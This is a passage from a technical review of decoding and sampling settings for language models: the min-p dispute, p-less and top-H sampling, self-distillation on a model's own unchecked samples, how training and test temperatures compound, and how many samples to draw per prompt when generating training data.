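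With b = 0.7, min-p scored 40.4% even at T = 3, about the same as greedy decoding (39.4%). But at that temperature, a cutoff of 0.7 corresponds to 0.7³ ≈ 0.34 in the original probabilities, so the model could choose only tokens that were originally at least a third as likely as the top one. At most positions, few tokens qualify. Nguyen and colleagues note that high values of b usually reduce diversity.

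Temperature alone is therefore a poor guide to how varied the samples are. *Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues) describes top-k, nucleus and min-p sampling as extremely sensitive to temperature, and proposes a rule whose cutoff does not depend on it.

### The dispute over human ratings

A sampler that still works at T = 2 is useful only if its results there are better in some way than those at T = 1. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by asking people to rate stories by Llama 3 70B from 1 to 10 for quality and for diversity. Each of the 54 participants whose answers they kept saw the same three stories per setting, at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3. The original paper concluded that min-p scored higher than nucleus sampling in all settings.

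Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-analysed the ratings and found that the original paper had left out a third of the scores, which participants had given to ordinary sampling without truncation. They also found that the original paper's statistical test had pooled all the settings, including nucleus sampling with p = 0.1, which almost always picks the top token. The three stories from that setting scored only about 2 for diversity, which pulled down the average for nucleus sampling.

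Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran 12 separate tests on the higher-diversity settings (p = 0.9 and b = 0.05), comparing min-p with each of the two alternatives on both scales at all three temperatures. Min-p scored significantly higher in five tests at the usual 5% level. After a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test when there are many, the only significant advantage left was in quality over ordinary sampling at T = 3.

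The samplers may still differ, since min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons, usually by a small margin. But everyone rated the same three stories for each setting, so a small lead may only mean that min-p happened to produce slightly better stories that time. Using more stories for each setting would solve this problem, but adding raters would not.

After meeting with the critics, Nguyen and colleagues ran a second study with full-length stories, new participants and instructions to penalise incoherence. They also changed the software, explaining that the first study had applied temperature after truncation, which makes truncation much stricter at high temperature. This order cannot fully explain the change in results, because the quality score for ordinary sampling, which has no truncation, also fell at T = 3, from about 6.8 in the first study to 1.0 in the second. The longer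 stories and stricter instructions may account for some of the change.

The average scores in the second study, with quality first and diversity second, were:

| Sampler | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 6.7 / 6.2 | 7.4 / 7.0 | 1.2 / 1.3 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 7.2 / 6.5 | 1.4 / 1.4 | 1.0 / 1.1 |
| Min-p, b = 0.1 | 7.6 / 7.0 | 7.5 / 7.1 | 5.8 / 5.9 |
| Min-p, b = 0.05 | 7.3 / 6.6 | 6.0 / 7.8 (disputed) | 1.3 / 1.3 |

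Min-p with b = 0.1 is the only sampler that still works at T = 3, which Nguyen and colleagues present as its core advantage. Schaeffer and colleagues respond that min-p clearly outperforms other samplers only in conditions where it scores lower than it does elsewhere. A user who wants good and varied stories would choose T = 1 or T = 2, where at least one nucleus setting scores about as well as min-p.

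If the disputed diversity score is 7.8, it is the highest in the study and would suggest that min-p at T = 2 can produce more variety than any other setting, with some loss of quality. Schaeffer and colleagues believe, from the published data, that the correct score is 5.8. In that case the highest score is 7.1, for min-p with b = 0.1 at T = 2, and nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 is only 0.13 points lower. The standard errors are about 0.36, so the study could not detect such a small difference.

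### What happens with equal tuning

Schaeffer and colleagues also suspected that min-p looked better partly because its developers had tried more settings for it than for other samplers. To test this, they ran GSM8K on nine models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. They tried six cutoffs each for top-k, nucleus and min-p sampling, and repeated everything with three random seeds. They then picked the same number of settings at random for each sampler and compared the best scores.

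In a blog post also titled *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the choice of sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that nucleus sampling did better for the other three. Nguyen and colleagues objected that the prompts used a format meant only for Llama models. A rerun with the standard format gave nearly the same results, except that min-p did better for two Gemma 2 models.

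The sweep is good evidence that min-p doesn't raise the best accuracy a model can reach on GSM8K. It is weaker evidence about the balance between accuracy and variety, because it didn't measure variety. Accuracy on GSM8K is usually highest at low temperatures, where truncation changes little, and at T = 0 all the samplers give the same answer, so a comparison of best scores was likely to end in a tie.

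Nguyen and colleagues measured the balance between accuracy and variety directly. They ran Mistral 7B on GSM8K with 20 combinations of settings for each sampler, took a majority vote over several answers, and used embeddings to measure the variety of the correct ones. Min-p was generally more accurate at a given level of variety. This is the best evidence for a real improvement, but it comes from one model, and embedding measures often reflect wording more than approach. The nucleus settings also clustered, so they may not have covered nucleus sampling's full range.

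In one test, GPT-4 Turbo judged creative writing from each sampler against writing from ordinary sampling at T = 1. The best min-p setting (b = 0.1 at T = 1.5) won 56.5% of the comparisons, but only 52.9% with a different random seed. Schaeffer and colleagues found that min-p had received about twice as many trials as nucleus sampling and ten times as many as ordinary sampling. When results are this noisy, extra tuning can easily create an apparent lead, because the sampler with the most trials has the best chance of a lucky high score.

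Nguyen and colleagues have corrected their paper by adding the missing ratings and replacing the lower of two available win rates for nucleus sampling with the higher one. They also withdrew the claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p, a figure that came from a text search with many false matches. They respond to the tuning objection in the revised paper by arguing that users normally pick a temperature first, so comparing samplers at fixed temperatures reflects real use.

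That reply is reasonable for someone who needs a high temperature for another reason, but it doesn't show that a high temperature is worth choosing. The revised paper still concludes that min-p consistently outperforms existing methods in quality and diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the data weakly suggest a benefit at high temperatures, where absolute performance is worse.

### p-less and top-H sampling

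Min-p uses only the top token's probability to set its cutoff. Two newer rules use the whole distribution.

Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, keep a token if its probability is at least the sum of all the squared probabilities:

p(v) ≥ Σ_u p(u)²

The sum is the chance that two tokens drawn independently from the distribution are the same. It is high when the probability is concentrated on a few tokens and low when it is spread over many. There is no setting to tune.

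Top-H sampling, from Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, limits entropy instead. It adds tokens in order of probability, starting with the most likely, and stops before their entropy exceeds 40% of the full distribution's entropy.

In the example of the lock and the fork, with temperature applied first, the four rules keep these numbers of tokens at T = 1, 2 and 3:

| Rule | Wrong tokens kept at the lock (of ten) | Good tokens kept at the fork (of four) |
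|---|---|---|
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0, 8, 10 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Min-p, b = 0.1 | 0, 0, 10 | 4, 4, 4 |
| p-less | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 2 |
| Top-H | 3, 3, 2 | 1, 1, 1 |

P-less protects the lock at every temperature, but it also discards at least half of the good options at the fork, and top-H keeps only one. Top-H would often keep more in real distributions, because their thousands of unlikely tokens raise its entropy limit. Still, the example shows that a rule can resist high temperatures by giving up much of the variety they were meant to provide.

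Tan and colleagues' own results support this. On a set of science questions, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 increased an n-gram diversity score only from 0.63 to 0.64 for both p-less and min-p sampling. With nucleus sampling, the score rose from 0.63 to 1.00, but much of that extra diversity came with wrong answers.

Tan and colleagues averaged accuracy over temperatures from 0.5 to 2. On GSM8K, Mistral 7B averaged 0.56 with p-less, 0.52 with min-p and 0.44 with nucleus sampling. In creative writing at T = 1, p-less had the highest win rate of the samplers tested for Mistral 7B but the lowest for Llama 2 7B.

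Schaeffer (2026), in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, raises the same objection to p-less as to min-p. The average includes high temperatures at which the other samplers break down, and each of them had only one default setting in the main comparison. When Tan and colleagues searched more widely, nucleus sampling with p = 0.4 averaged 0.264 for Llama 2 7B on GSM8K, almost the same as the 0.267 for p-less. The differences also largely disappeared in Schaeffer's preliminary tests with equal tuning. However, Schaeffer accepts that a robust sampler with nothing to tune would be useful.

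The evidence for top-H has a similar weakness. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tuned its entropy limit on 50 writing prompts but ran min-p and nucleus sampling at one fixed setting each. The gain over min-p that they emphasise most was on GSM8K with Llama 3.1 8B at T = 2, where top-H scored 39.4% and min-p 13.7%. But at T = 1 they measured only 48.9% for min-p with this model, whereas Nguyen and colleagues measured 82.2% with the same b. This gap suggests that the two test set-ups differed in some important way, so top-H's gain over min-p may not carry over to others.

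### Min-p in training data

Tajwar and colleagues (2025), cited by Nguyen and colleagues, used min-p to generate training examples of an agent exploring and solving tasks. They sampled from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at T = 1.5 with b = 0.3, after finding that this gave more diverse examples and higher accuracy than other sampling methods.

These settings are stricter than the high temperature suggests. A token had to be at least 16% as likely as the top one before temperature was applied (0.3 to the power 1.5 is 0.16), whereas b = 0.1 at T = 1 requires only 10%. The high temperature spread the probability more evenly over a short list of likely tokens rather than bringing in unlikely ones, which is a sensible way to add variety without many errors.

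Tajwar and colleagues compared the data the samplers produced, but not how well models performed after training on it. Nguyen and colleagues and their critics did not make that comparison either. A fair comparison would require tuning each sampler equally, training copies of one model on equal numbers of checked answers from each, and comparing the copies' pass@1 and pass@k.

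## Which sampling settings produce the most useful training data?

The most useful sampling settings are those that lead to the best model after training, and these may differ from the settings that give the best answers. In programming, training on unchecked answers sampled at a high temperature with strict truncation has produced a large gain. Unchecked answers have given mixed results at other settings and on other tasks. Few studies vary only the sampling settings, so much of the evidence is indirect.

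### Training on one unchecked answer per problem

In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues, the Apple researchers who divide programs into forks and locks, published a method that they call simple self-distillation. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, it had four steps:

1. They collected about 10,000 competitive programming problems without solutions.
2. They sampled one answer to each problem at T = 1.6, keeping at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position and then applying nucleus sampling with p = 0.8.
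3. They removed empty answers and one-line stubs, but did not run the programs or check whether they were correct.
4. They fine-tuned the same model on the remaining answers.

After training, pass@1 on the 131 problems in LiveCodeBench v6 rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. Pass@5 rose even more, from 53.5% to 71.6%, so the training does not seem to have made the model's answers more alike. The gains were largest on hard problems, where pass@5 rose from 31.1% to 54.1%. Changing the original model's temperature moved its pass@1 by only about 2 points, leaving it at least 11.8 points behind the trained model. On an older set of 374 problems, training raised pass@1 from 45.8% to 54.3%.

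All six models that Zhang and colleagues tested improved on LiveCodeBench v6:

| Model | T for training data | Truncation | T for testing | Pass@1 | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.8 | top-k 20, p = 0.8 | 0.7 | 12.7% → 16.2% | 23.0% → 24.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.6 | top-k 20, p = 0.8 | 1.1 | 34.0% → 41.5% | 41.0% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 1.6 | top-k 20, p = 0.8 | 0.9 | 42.4% → 55.3% | 53.5% → 71.6% |
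| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1.1 | top-k 20, p = 0.95 | 0.7 | 54.5% → 57.8% | 67.5% → 71.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 1.2 | top-k 20, p = 0.95 | 0.7 | 66.1% → 68.2% | 76.7% → 80.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.2 | none | 1.0 | 69.1% → 74.4% | 86.1% → 88.0% |

The two models with the highest training temperature gained the most, but they also differ from the others in ways that could explain the larger gains. For example, the Qwen thinking models trained for 300 steps and the instruct models for 2,500.

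Training only on programming problems also lowered some models' scores on other tests. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3% to 55.0% on the 2024 AIME maths competition and from 47.5% to 31.7% on a test of shell scripting. Llama's AIME score fell from 4.7% to 0.3%, because it often wrote a program instead of giving a number. The two 30-billion-parameter models changed by no more than 2 points on any of the other tests.

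### What the samples teach the model

A model trained on its own samples should learn nothing on average if they were drawn at T = 1 with no truncation. The samples already follow the model's own probabilities, so the updates from individual samples cancel out. Simple self-distillation avoids this by using temperature and truncation to change the probabilities before sampling.

Take the earlier example of a lock and a fork. Sampling with the settings for Qwen3-30B-Instruct would have this effect:

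| | Original model | Training samples |
|---|---|---|
| Lock: right token | 0.99 | 1 |
| Lock: ten wrong tokens together | 0.01 | 0 |
| Fork: four good tokens | 0.45, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.44, 0.34, 0.22, 0 |

At the lock, T = 1.6 lowers the right token's probability to 0.88. That is still above the 0.8 cutoff, so nucleus sampling removes all the wrong tokens. At the fork, the higher temperature makes the good tokens' probabilities more equal, but the cutoff removes one of those tokens. The method can therefore remove good options as well as errors.

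Zhang and colleagues split the training loss, the quantity that fine-tuning tries to reduce, into three parts and a constant. At a given position, S is the set of tokens that survive truncation, and K is the total probability that the model in training gives to them. The model's probabilities within S, rescaled to add up to one, are p_S, and the probabilities of the training samples are q. With sampling temperature T, the loss is

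loss = −log K + (1 − T) H_{1/T}(p_S) + T · KL(q ‖ p_{S,T}) + constant

- **−log K** falls as the model moves probability onto the surviving tokens. It trims the tail of unlikely tokens.
- **(1 − T) H_{1/T}(p_S)** changes how evenly the model spreads probability over the survivors. H is the Rényi entropy, a relative of ordinary entropy, with H_α(p) = log(Σ p^α) / (1 − α). When T is above 1, the factor 1 − T is negative, so a more even spread lowers the loss. When T is below 1, a sharper one does.
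- **T · KL(q ‖ p_{S,T})** keeps the model close to its original preferences. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match. Here p_{S,T} is p_S after applying temperature T.

At the lock in the example, only one token survives, so the second and third parts of the loss are zero and training can only raise K from 0.99 towards 1. At the fork, K starts at 0.90 and three tokens survive under the same settings, so training also evens out the probabilities of those three tokens.

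Measurements on Qwen3-30B-Instruct fit this account. After training, the model gave its most likely tokens more of the total probability. But when Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature at test time, truncation kept more tokens in the trained model than in the original.

### Could a decoder do the same without training?

Zhang and colleagues argue that no ordinary combination of temperature and truncation can match the trained model, because any single setting is a compromise between forks and locks. In their simulation, the original model's highest success rate was 8.3%, at T = 0.64, while the trained model reached 13.8% at T = 2.09.

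But the simulated model exactly copies the probabilities of its training samples, which a decoder can compute directly. The decoder could apply T = 0.9 and truncate, as the simulation does to generate the training data, then apply T = 2.09 and truncate again. This would give the same 13.8% without training. Zhang and colleagues object that truncating first preserves the original model's mistakes about which tokens to keep, but a model that exactly copied the samples would preserve them too.

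Their tests of the real model did not include such a two-step decoder, which might recover some of the 12.9-point gain. A single temperature is a limited tool. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) compares fine-tuning with seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5 on twelve models. No temperature combined valid outputs with well-matched probabilities the way fine-tuning did.

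Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that training does more than teach a model to copy its samples. After Qwen3-30B-Instruct was fine-tuned on its own untruncated T = 2 samples, most of which contained no usable code, its pass@1 score rose from 42.4% to 48.1% and its pass@5 score rose from 53.5% to 64.0%.

These scores come from the best combination of training checkpoint and test temperature, a choice that favours the trained model, but several neighbouring combinations scored within 1 or 2 points. The trained model also needed truncation at test time because its training had not removed the unlikely tokens.

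A model that copied the T = 2 samples perfectly would behave like the original model at about twice the test temperature. The original never scored above 43.5% at any temperature that Zhang and colleagues tried, so perfect copying is a poor explanation for the fine-tuned model's 48.1%. The gain probably comes from how fine-tuning generalises, perhaps because what the model learns at one position affects its choices at others. Correct programs in the training data are unlikely to explain the gain, because most of the samples contained no program.

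### Training and test temperatures multiply

If a model learns its samples' probabilities perfectly, the temperature used to generate the samples combines with the temperature used at test time. Sampling at temperature a raises each probability to the power 1/a. Applying temperature b to the trained model then raises the result to the power 1/b:

(p^(1/a))^(1/b) = p^(1/(ab))

The training and test temperatures multiply, so training on samples at T = 1.5 and testing at T = 0.8 should give the same probabilities as sampling from the original model at T = 1.2. If the samples were truncated during data generation, this rule applies only among the tokens that were kept.

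Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on Qwen3-30B-Instruct with five training temperatures from 0.5 to 2 and test temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5. When the training data was sampled without truncation, a curve based only on the product of the two temperatures explained about three quarters of the variation in pass@1 and peaked at a product of about 1.2.

The best training temperature therefore depends on the temperature at which people will sample from the trained model. For the two temperatures to have a product of 1.2, the training data must be generated at about T = 1.7 if people will sample at T = 0.7, or at T = 1.2 if they will sample at T = 1. An experiment that tests every trained model at the same temperature could favour one training temperature simply because it suits that test temperature.

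Truncating the sampling of training data raised the best score and let a wider range of products of the training and testing temperatures work. The best run in this set of experiments scored 49.7%, using T = 2 with top-k 10 for the data and T = 1.1 for testing, a product of 2.2. To save computing time, these runs used fewer training steps than the one that reached 55.3% with T = 1.6, so the two scores don't show that T = 1.6 is better than T = 2.

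### Unchecked answers at lower temperatures

Unchecked training data can also make a model worse at programming. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on its own answers to maths, science and programming questions. They sampled the answers at T = 0.8 with p = 0.95. In one version, they kept the answers without checking them. In another, they kept an answer only if the model itself judged, three times out of three, that it addressed the question, contained no errors and fully solved the problem.

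| Test | Before training | Unchecked answers | Self-checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (maths) | 59.3% | 62.3% | 63.7% |
| HMMT (maths) | 39.3% | 41.0% | 42.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 50.8% | 56.1% | 56.9% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 45.1% | 43.0% | 49.3% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 37.5% | 36.4% | 41.4% |

Training on unchecked answers improved the model's maths and science scores but lowered both programming scores. Self-checking mattered most in programming, but Zhang and colleagues did not use it in their programming work.

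The sampling settings may explain part of the conflict. In the example, T = 0.8 with p = 0.95 would remove the wrong tokens at the lock, as Zhang and colleagues' settings do. But these settings would also make the fork's probabilities less even than in the original model, changing them to 0.50, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.08. If much of the gain in programming comes from more even forks, they would not produce that part of the gain.

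However, Llama 3.1 8B improved in Zhang and colleagues' experiment when trained on data sampled at the same temperature, 0.8, although with a stricter cutoff. Lee and Liang also used different programming questions and a peak learning rate four times as high, so temperature may have had little to do with the fall in scores.

*Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough test of the prediction that a model learns nothing from training on its own samples drawn at T = 1 without truncation. The study applied simple self-distillation to an agent that fixes bugs in real software. The model, Qwen3.5-4B, made two attempts at each of 767 training tasks and then trained on all the attempts, including the failures. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks, rose from 44.2% to 47.0%. Reinforcement learning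 in the same study reached 48.0%.

The gain is 14 tasks out of 500, so chance could explain it. The gain could also arise because the prediction holds only on average, and the changes from a limited number of samples will not cancel out exactly. Light and colleagues also chose training tasks on which the model had both succeeded and failed in earlier attempts, which may have helped.

### Training towards a higher temperature directly

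Training on samples is a noisy way to teach a model a new temperature, because a sample shows only one of the possible next tokens at each position. In *Internalize the Temperature*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) still had models generate the training text, but trained them to match their own T = 1.2 probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at each position.

They used this on Qwen3 models whose output had become very predictable during reinforcement learning, and then continued the reinforcement learning. For comparison, they also tried raising the sampling temperature to 1.2 during reinforcement learning, without first changing the model. The scores below are averages over five maths benchmarks, with average accuracy first and pass@8 second:

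| Model | Reinforcement learning alone | Sampling at T = 1.2 | Training towards T = 1.2 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 29.4% / 43.3% | 30.9% / 44.7% | 31.5% / 46.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 34.3% / 51.6% | 35.9% / 52.7% | 36.6% / 54.7% |

Building the higher temperature into the model worked slightly better than applying it only during sampling. The differences are small, and three of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each. Still, the results suggest that raising the temperature moderately can help prepare a model for reinforcement learning, even though it teaches the model no new solutions.

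A mathematical result also supports using temperature for this. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that, of all the ways to raise a distribution's entropy by a given amount, temperature keeps it closest to the original in KL divergence. But KL divergence doesn't measure which tokens are correct, so the smallest overall change may still make errors at locks more likely.

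### What happens over repeated rounds

Developers can repeat the process by sampling from the newly trained model and training again. The product rule shows how a temperature that looks mild in one round can have a large effect over several. Suppose that each round uses the same temperature T with no truncation, and that the model learns its samples' probabilities perfectly. The first round raises the original probabilities p to the power 1/T and rescales them. The second round raises the result to the power 1/T again, which makes the total power 1/T². After m rounds, the probabilities are

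p_m(v) = p(v)^(1/T^m) / Σ_u p(u)^(1/T^m)

For three good options that start at 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, this gives:

| Rounds | T = 0.7 | T = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.69, 0.26, 0.05 | 0.56, 0.31, 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.79, 0.19, 0.02 | 0.52, 0.32, 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.88, 0.12, 0.005 | 0.49, 0.33, 0.18 |

At T = 0.7, the third option falls from one answer in ten to about one in 200. The loss is worse in practice because the next round would also sample at T = 0.7, which lowers the option's probability to about one in 2,000. At that rate, a set of 100 samples would have about a 95% chance of containing no examples of the option, and training on that set would not reinforce it.

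Training data can narrow from round to round even when each round starts from a fresh copy of the pretrained model. If the samples come from the latest trained model, the fresh copy learns that model's narrower probabilities. Generating every round's samples from the original model would prevent this, but developers would lose the benefit of sampling from a better model. Selecting the best answers in each round can narrow the data further.

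Temperatures above 1 keep the options varied but make wrong tokens more likely. Three rounds at T = 1.2 lower the right token's probability at the example's lock from 0.99 to 0.84. Yang and colleagues had to stop training before the rise in entropy accelerated. The same compounding probably explains the acceleration, because their method takes its target from the current model at every step.

Repeated truncation can protect "locks", the positions where one token is clearly correct, but it also removes good options elsewhere. If ten options are almost equally likely, nucleus sampling with p = 0.8 keeps eight of them in the first round, seven in the second and six in the third. A model that learned these samples perfectly would never produce the missing options, at any temperature. Narrowing caused by temperature alone is easier to undo. If a model learned its samples perfectly for three rounds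 at T = 0.7, sampling from it at about T = 2.9 would restore the original probabilities.

Real training never fits the samples perfectly, so these figures are a guide to the direction of change, not its exact size. They also don't measure whether the model's answers improve.

### Evidence from repeated training

*Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) found no improvement from three rounds of naive self-training on OLMo-2 base models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each round, a model generated a billion tokens of general text, starting from either an empty prompt or the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document. It then continued its pretraining on that text.

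Across six benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, depending on the prompt. The larger model's average fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. In a one-round comparison, training on a billion tokens from a curated collection of real text gave higher averages than training on generated text, so the training procedure itself was not the main problem.

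Filtering the text by how predictable it was to the model did not help. Nakamura and colleagues also found no consistent link between benchmark scores and the variety of the generated text, as measured by embeddings. Quality seemed to matter more than variety. In comparisons between the smaller model's text from empty prompts and real pretraining text, GPT-4o picked the generated text 11% of the time after one round and 1% after three.

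Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-improvement depends on people designing the process well, for example by choosing prompts and filters. Although simple self-distillation doesn't check the model's answers, it still fits that view because people chose the programming problems and sampling settings. But the two studies differ too much for a direct comparison. Nakamura and colleagues trained base models on open-ended text and varied the prompts and filters rather than the temperature, while the self-distillation study trained mostly instruct and thinking models on answers to specific problems.

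In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) tested several sampling temperatures in experiments that trained very small models for ten rounds. Their main experiments generated text without random sampling, and a single model trained on its own output rapidly got worse at predicting real text. Sampling at temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 2 helped limit the damage, as did replacing 10% of the generated text with real text in each round.

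Dividing the data among several models and pooling their output had a larger effect than either. Four models did better than one, two or sixteen when averaged over the ten rounds of the main experiments. A single model did best in the first few rounds, so a short experiment could have favoured it even though it did worse in the long run.

It is also unclear how much variety to aim for. Zhu and colleagues concluded that moderate variety helps and high variety harms, but they controlled variety by changing the number of story topics or replacing some questions with paraphrases of others, not by changing the temperature. They avoided temperature because they generated only one text from each prompt, and they argue that temperature is linked to variety mainly across repeated samples from the same prompt.

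A developer therefore cannot tell from their result whether T = 0.8 or T = 1.6 is moderate. Models trained only on generated data also did worse than models trained on the real data in every comparison, whatever the level of variety.

### Settings that published pipelines report

Published temperatures range widely, and it is hard to predict the resulting data from temperature alone. The table applies several reported settings to the example's fork and lock, assuming the software applies temperature before truncation. Tajwar and colleagues' min-p settings are the ones described earlier for training agents.

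| Study | What the model wrote | Settings | Good tokens at the fork | Wrong tokens at the lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Liang | Maths, science and programming answers | T = 0.8, p = 0.95 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.13, 0.08 | 0% |
| Light and colleagues | Explanations of its own repair attempts | T = 0.9 | 0.47, 0.30, 0.14, 0.09 | 0.5% |
| Light and colleagues | Repair attempts | T = 1 | 0.45, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 | 1% |
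| Zhang and colleagues | Programs, from Qwen3-30B-Thinking | T = 1.2, top-k 20, p = 0.95 | 0.42, 0.30, 0.17, 0.12 | 0% |
| Tajwar and colleagues | An agent's attempts at tasks | T = 1.5, min-p with b = 0.3 | 0.38, 0.29, 0.18, 0.14 | 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Programs, from Qwen3-30B-Instruct | T = 1.6, top-k 20, p = 0.8 | 0.44, 0.34, 0.22, 0 | 0% |

Tajwar and colleagues' settings, which use min-p, spread probability most evenly across the options at the fork. The settings with the highest temperature spread it less evenly because their strict cutoff removes an option. Min-p is therefore worth testing for simple self-distillation, although its advantage in this example may not carry over to a real model.

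Developers rarely choose these settings by comparing models trained on the resulting data. Lee and Liang used the same temperature and cutoff throughout, and varied only the number of answers and the strictness of the checks. Gurung and colleagues chose T = 1.5 based on how many problems the samples solved, not on what a model learned from them.

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a small pilot that compared models trained at different temperatures. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes the answers and a teacher model scores them token by token, so the temperature applied to the teacher's scores and not to the sampling. T = 0.75 gave the strongest result and became the working setting. But each temperature had only one training run, and according to the paper, the pilot does not establish 0.75 as the best choice.

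## How many answers should be sampled for each prompt?

Extra samples are worth generating as long as they add new correct approaches, or first correct answers to hard problems. An easy problem may stop yielding new approaches after a handful of samples, while a hard one can need hundreds. In tests with a fixed budget, training on many answers to a few questions has worked about as well as training on a few answers to many questions. Most of those tests used answers from a separate teacher model, so they are weaker evidence about self-generated data.

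### What extra samples buy

Suppose that a model takes a certain approach in a share q of its answers. One sample misses that approach with probability 1 − q, and k independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − q)^k. The chance that it appears at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^k

Take a model that uses one approach 80% of the time, another 15% and a third 5%:

| Samples | Chance that the 5% approach appears | Average number of approaches found |
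|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | 1.7 |
| 16 | 56% | 2.5 |
| 64 | 96% | 3.0 |

If an approach appears in 5% of a model's answers, going from 4 samples to 16 raises the chance of seeing it at least once by 37 percentage points. Going from 16 to 64 raises the chance by about as much again but takes 48 more samples instead of 12. A 95% chance of seeing an approach takes roughly 3/q samples, where q is the share of answers that use it. That is about 60 samples for a share of 5% and 300 for a share of 1%.

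If the developers keep only correct answers, an approach must also reach the right answer to enter the training data. Suppose an approach appears in 5% of samples and is right half the time. Only 2.5% of samples are then usable examples of it, and the chance of getting at least one from 16 samples drops from 56% to 33%.

More samples do not change the proportions, though. Of 64 answers, about 51 will use the favourite approach and three the rarest.

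### Near-copies and de-duplication

Removing near-copies does change the proportions. If the developers keep one answer for each of the three approaches, the rare approach makes up a third of the set.

Yuan and colleagues, who kept one correct answer for each distinct list of equations, counted those lists on GSM8K as they drew more samples per problem:

| Samples per problem | 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
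|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 1.17 | 1.44 | 1.74 | 2.20 | 2.93 | 3.94 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA 33B | 1.06 | 1.16 | 1.28 | 1.46 | 1.77 | 2.19 | 2.78 |

One sample can contain at most one list, so the counts apparently include the human-written solution. For the 7B model, the second and third samples each had about a one in seven chance of adding a new list, compared with about one in 38 for the last fifty samples.

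Accuracy showed the same diminishing returns. Three samples per problem raised accuracy by about 2 points over training on the human-written solutions alone, and 100 samples raised the 7B model's accuracy by about 6. Yuan and colleagues also trained on every correct answer from the 100 samples, including duplicates. This gave the 7B model about 53 answers per problem instead of five, but the results were similar. The smaller, de-duplicated sets did better for three of the four models and took much less time to train on.

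Raising the temperature can also produce more distinct lists. When Yuan and colleagues raised the 33B model's temperature from 0.7 to 1, the number of distinct lists in its 100 samples rose from 2.78 to 4.77, while the number of correct answers fell only from 89 to 82. The trend in the table suggests that reaching 4.77 at a temperature of 0.7 would have taken several hundred samples. Yuan and colleagues did not train a model on the more varied set.

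A pool of 400 samples per problem, 100 from each of four models, contained 12.84 distinct lists per problem. The 7B model reached 49.3% accuracy when trained on this pool, compared with 41.7% when trained on its own samples. If the number of distinct lists from the 7B model had kept growing at the same rate, 400 of its own samples would have contained about nine per problem. So the gain in variety probably came partly from the extra samples and partly from the mix of models.

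De-duplication can also keep a faulty method that happens to reach the right number, because it is likely to look distinct, while removing dozens of sound but similar answers. A graded measure of difference allows a less strict rule. *Exploring Solution Divergence and Its Effect on Large Language Model Problem Solving* (2025) proposes scoring how much the answers to a question differ and using the score to decide which ones to add or drop. Keeping only the top-scored answer, by contrast, discards every approach but one.

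### Easy problems crowd out hard ones

Drawing the same number of samples for every problem skews the training set toward easy problems. With 100 samples each, a problem the model solves 90% of the time contributes about 90 correct answers. A problem it solves 1% of the time contributes one on average, and 37% of such problems contribute none.

In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in MetaMathQA, a widely used set of generated maths answers. They examined the part based on questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems with five difficulty levels. The hardest level had the most problems but only 10.5% of the generated answers, and 51.1% of its problems had no generated answer.

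The imbalance should matter even more for self-generated data, because a model that already solves a problem nine times out of ten has little to learn from its own correct answers to that problem.

Tong and colleagues tested two ways to correct it. One kept sampling until every problem had 40 correct answers. The other set each problem's target in proportion to the model's failure rate on it, with up to 192 correct answers for the hardest problems and at least one for the easiest. Both need a cap on attempts, because a problem with a 1% success rate takes about 4,000 samples to yield 40 correct answers, and some problems may never yield any.

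A 7-billion-parameter maths model, DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, wrote all the answers. Tong and colleagues then trained four other models on sets of about 590,000 examples. These are average scores on six maths benchmarks:

| Model trained | Same number of attempts | Same number of correct answers | More correct answers for hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
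| DeepSeekMath 7B | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
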